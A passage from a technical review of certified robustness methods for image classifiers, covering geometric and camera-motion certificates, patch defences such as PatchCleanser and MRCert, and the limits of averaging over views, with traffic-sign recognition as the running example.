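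The table shows their certified accuracies on 500 images from each dataset and, for comparison, the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under the best attack they tried. Without an attack, the ordinary networks correctly classified 88.6% of the CIFAR-10 images and 74.4% of the ImageNet images.

| Change | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, ordinary network under attack | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
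| Brightness ±40% | 87.0% | 42.6% | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 82.4% | 9.6% | 61.4% |
| Rotation ±10° | 70.6% | 65.4% | – |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 21.4% | 30.4% |
| Scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 51.2% | 26.4% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 61.4% | 9.0% | 26.8% |
| The same, plus pixel changes of L2 size up to 0.05 | 55.2% | 0.4% | 26.6% |

The CIFAR-10 results are impressive because certified accuracy against every rotation in the range is higher than an ordinary network's accuracy against the few rotations that were tried. Certification usually took less than 200 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet. None of the images were chosen to show traffic signs, but CIFAR-10 images are the same size as many sign crops, so the CIFAR-10 results are probably the better guide to sign recognition.

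On ImageNet, the noise that gave the best certified accuracy for rotation reduced accuracy on unrotated images from 74.4% to 46.2%. Under the scaling attacks, the ordinary network still classified 49.8% of images correctly, compared with 36.4% for the certified one, so it would be the better choice if known scaling attacks were the only concern.

The ranges also need to be compared with conditions on the road. A sign grows eightfold in the image as the camera approaches from 40 feet to 5 feet. This far exceeds ±30%, but cropping and rescaling remove most of the change. The remaining variation comes from error in drawing the box, and ±30% is a generous allowance for that. Signs also rarely appear rotated by 30° within the image unless the pole is bent. Drivers more often see a sign from the side, which makes its far edge look shorter than its near edge, an effect that rotating and scaling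 the image cannot reproduce.

Another difficulty is that these accuracies start from an upright test photograph and cover rotated copies of it, but a car receives only the already rotated picture. This makes no difference for pixel noise, because if the received image lies within the radius of the original, the original also lies within the same radius of the received image. It does matter for rotation, because interpolation loses information and the rotation can't be undone exactly.

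Fischer and colleagues address this by bounding every original image that could have produced the received one. In their worked example, the rotation is known to lie between 23° and 26°, and the calculation narrows one pixel of the original to values between 0.73 and 1. A version that needs less computation relies on an error bound that holds for most images of the same kind. They applied it to 100 handwritten digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30°. For 91 of them, they certified that the unseen original would receive the same label, which was correct.

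A correct theorem does not guarantee robustness if the program that applies it has a bug. Fischer and colleagues replaced some of their published results after fixing a bug in their software, and Li and colleagues corrected their first implementation after a colleague found an error in it.

Later work has extended smoothing to other transformations and systems. *GSmooth* (2022) targets transformations whose combined effect has no simple formula, which are too complex for the methods above. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies detectors that combine several sensors. A detector has to locate an object as well as name it, so the certificates give lower bounds on the detection rate and on the overlap between the predicted and true boxes.

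### Bounding every pixel

A second family of methods certifies the network itself without a vote over random samples, so an unlucky sample cannot make the certificate wrong. These methods calculate a lower and an upper limit for each pixel's value over a range of angles, then pass the limits through the network layer by layer. If the lower limit on the correct class's score is above the upper limit on every other class's score, no angle in the range can change the network's answer.

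The simplest version is interval bound propagation, which stores only a lower and an upper bound for each value. Suppose that, over some range of angles, one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3. If a neuron computes three times the first minus the second, its output must lie between 3 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.9 and 3 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.7.

These limits are valid but loose, because they ignore that both pixels depend on the same angle. If both pixels rise together as the picture turns, the low value of the first never occurs with the high value of the second, and the true range is only 1.1 to 1.5. If the proof requires an output above 1, it fails with interval limits even though the network meets the requirement. This looseness builds up from layer to layer.

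DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, keeps track of the angle θ by enclosing each pixel between two straight lines:

Aθ + B ≤ pixel value ≤ A′θ + B′

Intervals are the special case in which both lines are flat. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepG finds the lines. DeepG rotates the image to a sample of angles and fits the closest line that stays below the pixel's value at all of them. The value might still dip below the line between two samples, so DeepG calculates how fast the value can change and lowers the line enough to rule this out. It fits the upper line the same way, then passes both through the network.

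In Li and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, their smoothing method certified 70.6% of images for rotations of up to 10°, DeepG 62.5%, and the interval method 20.2%. For rotations of up to 30°, DeepG certified 10.6% and the interval method none. Neither certified any images for scaling by up to 30%. The comparison limited DeepG and the interval method to 1,000 seconds per image, so their slowness may explain part of the gap. But their certificates hold with certainty, and the car would run the network once per image instead of the hundreds of times that smoothing needs.

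Certification has become considerably faster since. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) computes interval limits for all pixels in parallel on a graphics processor, fast enough to repeat at every training step, so networks can be trained to be easy to certify. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, of Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, regard these limits as too loose, though splitting the range into many small pieces partly compensates. Their version of DeepG replaces its step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate at once. It runs up to 526 times as fast and is equally precise.

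Attackers can use the same calculation. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to prove that an altered image will fool a network under every rotation or shift in a range, whereas EOT only makes this likely for the views it samples.

### Moving the camera

None of the changes so far reproduces what a car's camera sees as the car drives past a sign. Hu and colleagues came closer with camera-motion smoothing, which takes the vote over random camera positions and directions. Successive camera movements combine into a single movement, so driving forward one metre and then another is the same as driving forward two. But the method requires computing what the camera would see from each new position, which takes a three-dimensional model of the scene because a single photograph doesn't contain that information.

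Hu and four colleagues supplied such a model for VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which programs try to prove or refute statements about neural networks. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), their benchmark, MetaRoom, uses a dense point cloud of measured points to compute images of indoor objects from different camera positions. The networks are small, with four or six convolutional layers, and classify objects into 20 categories.

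The movements in the benchmark are minute, such as 0.01 millimetres along one axis or 0.00025° of rotation. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 46 centimetres between frames of a camera that takes 30 a second, which is more than 40,000 times the 0.01 millimetres in the benchmark. Proofs over such small ranges show that the mathematics works, but a car would need an enormous number of them to cover a single approach to a sign.

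Research on robots uses larger movements. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (August 2026), the camera watching a robot may rotate by up to 1° about each axis and shift by up to 1 millimetre along each. The evaluation draws these offsets at random, and the guarantee is probabilistic, as the title indicates.

Traffic signs are easier than rooms in one respect, because they are flat. Two photographs of a flat surface are related by a formula called a homography, so one photograph is enough to calculate how the sign would look from elsewhere. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use this to prove robustness to camera movement without a three-dimensional model. The homography is

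H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹

Here K describes the camera's lens, R its rotation and t its change of position, while n is the direction the sign faces and d is the distance from the camera to the plane of the sign. Because the formula divides by d, the same movement changes the image more at close range. Driving one metre closer enlarges a sign by about 3% from 40 metres away but by 25% from 5 metres.

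Once H is known, each pixel's value is a function of the camera's position, and the program can enclose that function between lines, as DeepG does. One line on each side is often not enough. In one of the paper's examples, a pixel of a sign changes from black to white to grey as the camera turns by 10°. Durand and colleagues therefore use several line segments on each side. Their program is up to 89% faster than the earlier method it builds on, and its bounds are up to 7% tighter.

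The proof assumes the lens distortion is known and nothing comes between the camera and the sign. It also treats the new view as a resampled version of the original photograph. A real camera that moves closer records details the original lacks, so the certificate covers an approximation of what the car's camera would record.

VNN-COMP also has a traffic-sign benchmark, which uses binarized networks trained on GTSRB. Most of their weights and internal values can only be −1 or +1. This saves memory and computing time in a car, but it makes proofs harder. If a sum inside the network could be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.2, the next value could be either −1 or +1, so a tiny uncertainty in the input becomes the largest possible uncertainty in that value.

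Durand and colleagues applied their method to VNN-COMP benchmarks and report that some of the competition's networks are systematically vulnerable to camera movement. In a separate case study, they found practical vulnerabilities in a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible. Networks trained for robustness might do better, since Li and colleagues got their much higher figures from networks trained on randomly altered images.

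## The case for proving robustness to stickers

A bold sticker changes a few pixels by far more than the certificates for viewpoint and lighting allow. Certificates for stickers limit the area of the change instead of its strength, so most of the image is still trustworthy. The defender has to base the answer on that part, knowing the size of the sticker but not its position.

### Bounds, bands and small windows

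*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) produced the first patch certificates, using interval bound propagation. The method lets pixels under the patch take any value between 0 and 1 and keeps all others at their exact values. A full proof has to cover all 784 positions of a 5-by-5 patch in a 32-by-32 image. Such wide intervals soon become useless in a deep network, so the method needs small networks and training that takes a lot of computation. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that the method's certified accuracy was still higher than the accuracy under attack of two earlier, unproven defences.

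Levine and Feizi adapted randomized smoothing to patches in the same year. Their classifier labels the image from one narrow band at a time and outputs the label with the most votes. Suppose the image is 32 pixels wide and a 4-pixel-wide band starts at each column, wrapping around at the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 bands. Each of those bands could switch its vote from the correct sign to the runner-up, narrowing the lead by two. If the lead is more than 16 votes, such as 25 to 7, no patch of that width can change the result. The program counts all the bands instead of sampling them, so the certificate holds with certainty.

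PatchGuard, published in 2021, uses a network whose internal features each depend on a small window of the image, so a patch can corrupt only the features whose windows it touches. The defence then combines the features in a way that limits the influence of a few corrupted ones.

Defences that use bands or small windows lose accuracy because they show the network very little of the image at once. A narrow band through a speed-limit sign, for example, may not contain one whole digit. On ImageNet, the best of these early defences classified only about 55% of unattacked photographs correctly, compared with more than 80% for ordinary networks.

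### Hiding a sticker without knowing where it is

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers a small part of the image with a blank square, called a mask, and runs an ordinary classifier on the rest. It repeats this with masks in different places, so that at least one hides the sticker completely.

The masks must be somewhat larger than the patch. If the patch is p pixels wide and each mask starts s pixels after the last, a mask width of

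m = p + s − 1

leaves no gaps. Saxena and colleagues' set-up for road signs has p = 5 and s = 5, so each mask is 9 pixels wide. Along a row of 32 pixels, the masks start at pixels 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23. The first hides any patch that starts at pixels 0 to 4, the next any patch that starts at 5 to 9, and so on to the right-hand edge. Six positions across and six down give 36 masks.

PatchCleanser first classifies the image once with each mask. It then has three ways to reach an answer:

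- Case I: All the one-mask predictions agree, and PatchCleanser returns that label.
- Case II: The predictions disagree. PatchCleanser takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the label never changes, PatchCleanser returns it.
- Case III: No minority label passes this test, and PatchCleanser returns the majority label.

Suppose a sticker makes a classifier read a 30 sign as 80, and only one of the 36 masks hides it. The classifier reads "30" with that mask and "80" with each of the other 35. PatchCleanser then keeps the mask that gave "30" and adds each of the others to it, one at a time. The sticker is already hidden, so the answer should stay "30", and PatchCleanser returns "30" even though most of the masks gave "80" at first.

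A cleverer attacker might design the sticker so that the answer is "50" under one of the masks that doesn't hide it, hoping this wrong minority answer will pass the test. But the second masks include the one that hides the sticker. When PatchCleanser adds that mask, the answer changes to "30", so "50" fails the test.

The proof turns this example into a theorem. Let x be the unattacked image, y its correct label and f the classifier, and let x ⊙ m stand for the image with mask m applied. The theorem requires that

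f(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ) = y for every pair of masks i and j

where i = j means a single mask. Now let x′ be the same image with any permitted patch, and let m\* be a mask that covers the patch. With m\* in place, the patched and unpatched images are identical, because they differed only under the mask. It follows that m\* gives the label y, both alone and together with any other mask. None of the three cases can then return a wrong label:

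- In Case I, all the masks agree. One of them is m\*, which gives y, so the shared label is y.
- In Case II, a wrong label would have to survive every second mask. It cannot survive m\*, which restores y.
- In Case III, a wrong majority would make y a minority label. But y passes the test in Case II when m\* is the first mask, so PatchCleanser would already have returned it.

The argument makes no assumption about how f works or what the sticker looks like, so it holds for a classifier of any design and an attacker who knows everything about the defence. The program certifies an image by checking the label under every pair of masks, without simulating an attack. With 36 masks, this takes 666 predictions, 630 for pairs of different masks and 36 for single masks.

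The table shows results that Xiang and colleagues compiled for one square patch placed anywhere in the image. The patch covers 2.4% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images and 2% in ImageNet images.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unattacked | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, unattacked | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 47.8% | 30.8% | – | – |
| Voting over bands | 83.9% | 56.2% | 44.4% | 14.0% |
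| PatchGuard, better version | 84.6% | 57.7% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 98.7% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 62.1% |

Some of the improvement comes from the classifier, a vision transformer that the older methods could not have used. With a more conventional ResNet, PatchCleanser still certified far more images than those methods did, 78.8% on CIFAR-10 and 53.0% on ImageNet. With the vision transformer, it certified more ImageNet photographs than the older defences classified correctly without an attack.

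### Road signs with the centre hidden

Most objects in these datasets are still recognizable with a corner or two missing. A dog has a head, legs and fur, but a 30 sign and an 80 sign differ only in one digit near the centre. Saxena and colleagues found that, because of this, PatchCleanser can certify very few images on GTSRB with normally trained networks. It certified 1.7% of the test images with a small network that has five convolutional layers and takes 32 by 32 pixel images, and 4.8% with a ResNet-50 that takes 128 by 128 pixel images.

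The position of the mask explains the failure. The small network had an error rate of about 3% with a single mask at the border of the image, but 50% to 59% with any one of the four masks over the centre. PatchCleanser denies a certificate if even one of the 666 answers is wrong. With this network, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test set.

Saxena and colleagues' remedy, mask-aware training, trains the network on masked copies like those it will have to classify. It covers each training image with two of the defence's 36 masks. It draws one mask uniformly at random from the whole set. It draws the other from the central 4-by-4 block half of the time and from the whole set otherwise, so this mask falls in the central block in about 72% of the images. The network learns to give the correct label from what remains visible. PatchCleanser's masks and rules stay the same,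 so the proof still applies.

| Network and training | Unattacked, no defence | Unattacked, PatchCleanser | Certified | With patch, no defence | With patch, PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

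Saxena and colleagues report that ordinary accuracy drops by 0.6 points for the small network and 2.4 for the ResNet. Each figure compares two networks running inside PatchCleanser. A carmaker would be giving up a normal ResNet with no defence, and compared with that, accuracy on unattacked signs falls from 99.2% to 93.7%, or from 16 errors to 126 on 2,000 images. Much of the loss comes from PatchCleanser itself, which can go wrong without any sticker. If a mask hides part of a digit and the network classifies what is left as another number, that prediction may stay the same whichever second mask is added, in which case PatchCleanser will return it.

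The last column is much weaker evidence than the certified figures, because the attack was not adaptive. The attack was also weak, since undefended networks still classified 70% to 81% of the patched signs correctly. When Xiang and colleagues attacked an undefended classifier on CIFAR-10 with a patch of the same relative size at one random position, the classifier's accuracy fell to 4.2%. With ten positions and twice as many steps, accuracy fell to zero. The stronger attack also lowered PatchCleanser's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.2% to 69.9%, while the certified figure stayed at 63.6%.

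Although the certified figures do not depend on the attack, they depend on the sample. Saxena and colleagues tested only 2,000 images, many of which show the same physical signs, and trained each network once, so another run might give a noticeably different result. They also used only digital patches. The theorem covers every patch of the permitted size in the image file, but it does not establish how a real sticker would appear in that file after printing and photography.

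The jump from 4.8% to 60.0% is also partly due to the baseline. PatchCleanser normally comes with Cutout training, which blanks out two random squares in each training image, but Saxena and colleagues left this out of their baseline. Xiang and colleagues had already measured Cutout's effect on photographs of house numbers, where the network must also read digits in 32-by-32 images. Against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser certified 0.9% of images with a normally trained ResNet and 65.3% with Cutout. Ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 96.6% to 96.9%. The comparison is imperfect because house numbers fill more of the image than the digits on a road sign, but it suggests that Cutout alone might achieve much of the gain on signs.

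*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) searches for the masks that most increase the network's loss on each training image. Trying every pair of 36 masks would take 666 predictions per image. Greedy Cutout instead finds the single worst mask, keeps it in place and tries each of the other 35 with it, which takes 71 predictions. A variant that starts with larger masks and then narrows the search needs about 26. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 3% of the image, training with these masks raised certified accuracy from 58.1% with Cutout to 62.3%.

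Mask-aware training takes less compute than Greedy Cutout because it draws its masks at random instead of searching for them. But its bias towards the centre is fixed in advance, while Greedy Cutout finds the masks that the current network handles worst. Saha and colleagues did not test road signs, and Saxena and colleagues did not compare their method with either form of Cutout. Nobody can yet say which of the three methods works best on signs, though comparing them would take little compute.

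### Newer certificates

Several later defences build on double masking. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply it to a network's intermediate features instead of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to classifiers that label several objects in one image, and still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label classifiers.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, using only one round of masking. It places the masks so that any patch lies completely inside k of them, with k = 6 in the main tests. If the masked copies get different labels, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if no label does. The idea is that the classifier will give the correct label to all k copies in which a mask hides the patch.

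Their theorems prove that the masks cover every patch, but coverage alone does not guarantee that this voting rule returns the correct label, and they offer no proof that it does. Suppose the six masks that hide a sticker give "30", and one other mask also gives "30". If the attacker can make exactly six of the remaining masked copies give "80" and the rest "50", then "30" has seven votes and "80" has six, and the rule returns "80".

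CertMask's reported 75.5% is also close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports on the same dataset and patch size. Minority Reports only detects an attack, which is easier to certify than recovering the correct label. Without a proof of the voting rule, CertMask's figure should not count as certified accuracy. Its speed is not a decisive advantage, because Xiang and colleagues describe a variant of PatchCleanser in which masks that gave different labels compete in pairs. Like CertMask, this variant needs a number of predictions that grows only in proportion to the number of masks. It keeps PatchCleanser's original certificates but loses some ordinary accuracy.

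PatchCleanser certifies test images that are known to be clean and correctly labelled, but a car on the road receives images that may already contain a sticker. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that running the same check on such an image, with the network's own answer in place of the label, always fails if the clean image has a certificate and the sticker has changed the network's answer. The certificate means that every masked copy of the clean image gives the correct label. The mask that hides the sticker therefore still gives the correct label, while the unmasked image gives a wrong one. Because these answers disagree, the program cannot issue a certificate. PatchCleanser still returns the correct label in this situation, but it cannot signal that the label is certain.

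Voting over bands can provide such a certificate. If no single patch could overturn the vote on the received image, then removing a sticker could not overturn it either, because that changes the same pixels. MRCert provides one by using more masks. It first checks whether some pair of masks changes the network's answer. If so, it looks for one mask after which every further pair leaves the answer unchanged, and returns that answer. It certifies the answer if every further set of three masks also leaves it unchanged. The extra masks are necessary because the proof must allow for a second patch in addition to one that may already be there.

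Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels, with 16-by-16-pixel patches. MRCert returned and certified the correct label for 35.1% of the photographs that the attack had caused the undefended network to misclassify. PatchCURE certified none of them, as the theorem predicts. The trade-off is lower certified accuracy on clean photographs, 57.8% compared with PatchCURE's 63.5%, though ordinary accuracy is almost the same. The certificate also assumes that the received image contains at most one patch and that the network would have classified the clean image correctly.

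Zhou and colleagues did not test road signs, which would be much harder to recognize under four masks. Four of the 9-by-9-pixel masks used by Saxena and colleagues could hide almost a third of a 32-by-32-pixel image, including every digit of a speed limit.

### A limit that training cannot raise

Saha and colleagues note that PatchCleanser cannot certify an image if two masks hide the object completely. For road signs, a more general limit applies to every defence, with or without masks.

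If two photographs show different signs but differ only inside a region that a permitted patch could cover, no classifier can have correct certificates for both. An attacker who starts with the photograph of sign A can copy that region from the photograph of sign B and paste it in, which reproduces the photograph of B exactly. A correct certificate for the first photograph means the classifier must still output "A" after this change, but a correct certificate for the second means it must output "B" for the same image.

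The limit also applies when it takes two patches to cover the difference between the photographs. Suppose the photographs of A and B differ only in regions R₁ and R₂, each small enough for one patch. Replacing R₁ in the photograph of A with the content from B gives an image that differs from A only in R₁ and from B only in R₂, so an attacker can produce it from either photograph with a single patch. If both photographs were certified, the classifier would have to label this image as both A and B. Two signs must therefore remain distinguishable after the removal of any two patch-sized regions, even though the attacker has only one patch.

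On speed-limit signs, an 8 is roughly a 3 with its left side closed. If the digits are about ten pixels high in a 32-by-32 image, two 5-by-5 patches, one above the other, are enough to close both gaps. Closing only the upper gap produces something like a 9, which is one patch away from both a 3 and an 8. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it can't have correct certificates for both a 30 sign and an 80 sign in the same place.

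PatchCleanser needs an even larger difference between signs, because its masks are larger than the patch. If photographs of two different signs differ only under a pair of masks, they are identical once masked, and the network can't label both correctly. Two 9-by-9 masks cover up to 162 pixels, compared with 50 for two patches, and when placed side by side, the masks hide most of a two-digit number. Smaller masks would reduce the difference required but take many more predictions. Masks of 5 by 5 pixels, the smallest possible size, would have to start at all 784 positions, and certifying one image would take 307,720 predictions instead of 666.

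This argument doesn't set a maximum certified accuracy for GTSRB, because no two of its photographs are identical apart from a small part of the sign. A network might tell a 30 sign from an 80 sign by the houses behind it and be certified on that basis. Such a certificate would be worse than none, because it would guarantee the answer "30" for every small change to the sign, including the change to a genuine 80. The same applies to warning signs that differ only in a small pictogram. The problem is smaller for stop signs, because their shape, colour and four letters are spread over the whole face.

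It therefore matters which signs make up the 60.0% that Saxena and colleagues certified, but they don't give the figure for speed limits after mask-aware training. Of their 2,000 test images, 1,349 show signs other than speed limits, so a network could reach 67% without certifying any speed limits. The overall figure could mean good protection for all types of sign, or no protection for speed limits, the type that cars display most.

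Better training can bring a network closer to the limit, but raising the limit requires changing the signs. Shua and colleagues' redesigned signs, with new symbols and colours, made attacks harder in simulation. In signs designed for certification, the differences between any two signs would have to be spread too widely for two patches to cover. The simplest way to do this is to repeat a sign's number in three places, too far apart for one patch to reach two of them. A sticker could then falsify only one copy, and the majority would still be correct. A coloured pattern repeated around the border could serve the same purpose without adding more digits for drivers to read.

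## Can an average over viewing conditions support a proof?

The certificates for stickers apply to one image at a time, but a car's camera may capture a printed pattern from many distances and angles. EOT and the training and testing methods built on it average over these views. An average over views can support a proof only if the proof covers every allowed pattern in each view before averaging.

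### Two claims about patterns and views

Let x be a sign, y its correct label and f the classifier. Let δ be a pattern from the set Δ that the threat model allows, and let t be a view from a set T of camera positions and lighting. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". EOT tries to find a pattern that makes this claim true:

∃ δ in Δ: f misreads t(x + δ) in a large share of views t

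A certificate for the whole set of views would establish a different claim:

∀ t in T, ∀ δ in Δ: f( t(x + δ) ) = y

One pattern that succeeds in one view refutes the second claim. An EOT pattern with a low average success rate can therefore disprove robustness, as long as the pattern and the view in which it succeeds belong to the sets the claim covers.

A failed search for an adversarial pattern does not prove robustness, because the program may have stopped at a weak pattern. The tuned random defence of Sitawarin and colleagues kept 70.8% accuracy against standard EOT but only 6.3% against a better search. A search can also fail because no single pattern can work under the chosen transformations. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which no pattern can survive. A defender who tests with a very wide range of views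 may find no pattern that works in most of them, although an attacker could easily make one for a narrower range.

Athalye and colleagues state that EOT "gives no guarantees" for views outside the chosen distribution. For their printed objects they used an approximate distribution, because the true one would require a perfect model of lighting, printing and cameras. An approximation is often good enough for an attacker, who can print the pattern and see whether it works, but a defender can't check a claim about every pattern by printing and testing.

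### Views that the average gives up

Even within the chosen distribution, a pattern can have a high average and still fail from some views. In the earlier toy example, a pattern was two numbers between −1 and 1, weighted (3, −1) from one viewpoint and (−1, 3) from the other. The best pattern was (1, 1) when both viewpoints counted equally.

Suppose that the viewpoint with weights (3, −1) now accounts for 90% of views and the other for 10%. The average weights are

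0.9 × (3, −1) + 0.1 × (−1, 3) = (2.6, −0.6)

The pattern (1, −1) now has the highest average score, 3.2. It scores 4 in the common view and −4, the worst possible score, in the rare one. The pattern (1, 1) still scores 2 in both views, but a program that maximises the average score would choose (1, −1) instead.

The logarithm in EOT's formula reduces this effect by penalising bad failures in individual views. If a score s gives the target class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), EOT finds a pattern that works in both views when their shares are 90% and 10%. The pattern fails in the rarer view only when that view's share falls below about 4%.

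The failure of (1, −1) in the rare view does not show that the classifier is safe there, because the pattern (−1, 1) scores 4 in that view. Similarly, ShapeShifter's failure at 60°, an angle its training had not simulated, is poor evidence that the detector would resist a pattern made for that angle.

*Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compares how often an attack succeeds on average with how often it succeeds on every version of an image. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, the researchers made one pattern for six versions: the original, two mirror images, a crop and two changes of brightness or tone. With equal weights, as in EOT, the patterns fooled four networks on 85% to 91% of the individual versions, but on all six versions of only 56% to 72% of the photographs. Giving more weight to the versions that were hardest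 to attack raised the share of photographs fooled on all six to between 60% and 77%.

Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022) found the same weakness in attacks on networks that recognize three-dimensional shapes, in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. Objects optimised with EOT still failed to fool the networks under some transformations, so they replaced random transformations with a search for the ones that most hindered the attack. That search can also miss the worst case. They look for several bad transformations at once because a gradient search easily gets stuck at one that is worse only than its neighbours.

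### What a sample of views can prove

Random sampling can bound the error rate, with a stated confidence, for a single pattern chosen in advance. Suppose a tester puts one sticker on a sign, draws 1,000 views independently from a fixed distribution, and finds that the classifier reads all of them correctly. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate for this sticker is below 0.3%.

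Attackers can use sampling too. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) estimates that one of its attacks stays effective under 96.1% of random disturbances, and guarantees with 95% probability that the true figure is above 91.1%.

Several methods certify a network against random changes rather than changes an attacker chooses. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) puts an upper bound on the probability that noise from a known distribution causes an error, on the grounds that requiring no errors is often too strict. *CC-Cert* (2021) bounds the probability that a random transformation of an image changes the prediction, and estimates this bound from how much sampled transformations change the network's output. *PROVEN* (2018) can certify larger changes than a worst-case proof can, because it accepts 99.99% confidence instead of certainty.

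These guarantees suit conditions nobody controls, such as the weather or a shaking camera, but not a sticker whose colours an attacker chooses because they are unusually harmful. A 5-by-5-pixel colour patch in a fixed position has 256^75 possible versions, or about 10^180. If a tester tried 1,000 random ones without an error, the same calculation would show that fewer than 0.3% of all versions cause an error. That could still leave more than 10^177 harmful patches, and the attacker needs only one. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) concludes that random sampling would need exponentially much computation to detect such attacks reliably, because so few random changes alter the label.

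More views would not solve this problem. For any classifier and distribution of views, some patch has the highest error rate. The choice of views to test doesn't affect which patch that is, so 1,000 views of that patch without an error would be enough to bound its error rate, and therefore every other patch's. But nobody knows which patch it is, and a gradient search may return a much weaker one.

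### Why randomized smoothing is different

Randomized smoothing also relies on an average, since it classifies an image by a vote over many noisy copies. This average can support a proof because a theorem limits how far it can move under any allowed change to the image.

The limit comes from the overlap between the noisy copies of the original image and those of the changed one. A small change shifts the distribution of copies only slightly, so most copies that were likely before are still likely after. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the attacker makes a change of L2 size 0.5. The two distributions then differ by 38% in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the correct label had 99% of the votes before the change, it must keep at least 61% for any classifier. The formula of Cohen and colleagues uses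 the shape of the noise more precisely and guarantees about 91%.

*UniCR* (2022) extends this reasoning to noise from any continuous distribution. If the winning label's vote share is high enough and the runner-up's is low enough, no change by the attacker up to a calculated size can alter the label. The average is only over noise that the defender adds.

Averaging over camera positions and lighting does not limit a sticker's effect in this way. No change of distance or light within the usual ranges makes a clean sign look as if it had a bold sticker on it, so pictures of the clean sign and the altered sign hardly overlap. The classifier could therefore be right on every picture of the clean sign and wrong on every picture of the altered one. The random defences that Sitawarin and colleagues broke also lacked such a limit.

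### A patch certificate in every sampled view

Sampling and certificates can work together if each does the part it is suited to. A tester draws views at random and, instead of trying stickers, computes a patch certificate in each one. The certified share of the sample then gives a lower limit q for the whole distribution of views:

P over t [ ∀ δ in Δ: f( t(x + δ) ) = y ] ≥ q

Here f includes the defence, such as double masking, and Δ contains every patch the certificate covers in the image. If all 1,000 sampled views had certificates, the tester could say with 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of views were safe from every such patch. The calculation is the same as for a single sticker, but the result covers all 10^180 versions.

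The 1,200 of 2,000 GTSRB images that Saxena and colleagues certified, or 60.0%, show how this works with a less perfect result. The Clopper–Pearson method, which works out the exact probabilities of such counts, gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 58%. A simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality, appears in *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026), where it turns a share of certified examples into a guarantee for the population they came from. For certificates that hold with certainty, the limit is

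s/m − √( ln(2/ψ) / (2m) )

where s of m examples have certificates and ψ is the accepted chance of error. With s = 1,200, m = 2,000 and ψ = 0.05, this gives 57%.

Both calculations assume that the images are independent random draws from the population being described. The 2,000 images are a random subset of the 12,630 GTSRB test images, so the limit of 58% is valid for that test set. Extending it to German roads in general is harder because the test images show only about 421 different signs, 30 times each, and photographs of the same sign are likely to pass or fail together. If they always did, the sample would be equivalent to roughly 400 independent images or fewer, and the lower limit would be about 56%.

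The figure also averages over both signs and views. A certified share of 60% could mean that each sign is certified in 60% of its views, or that 60% of signs are certified in every view and the rest in none. The average can therefore hide an unprotected sign, just as EOT's average can hide a view in which a pattern fails. To learn how well a particular sign is protected, a tester would have to sample many views of that sign.

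### One sticker for all views

A separate certificate for each view demands more than is necessary against a printed sticker, which can't change from one view to the next. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, prove the corresponding inequality for one pattern that an attacker adds to many images:

max over δ of the average loss ≤ average of the (max over δ of the loss)

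In the toy example with equal weights, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. Any guarantee against separate patterns therefore also holds against one shared pattern, but it may understate how safe the classifier is.

Suppose the toy classifier misreads the sign when a pattern scores more than 3. An attacker can reach 4 in either view with a pattern made for that view, so neither view can be certified on its own. But the two scores of a single pattern (a, b) add up to 2a + 2b, which is at most 4, so they can't both exceed 3. At least one view is therefore always safe, and a method that takes the shared pattern into account can certify 50% instead of 0%.

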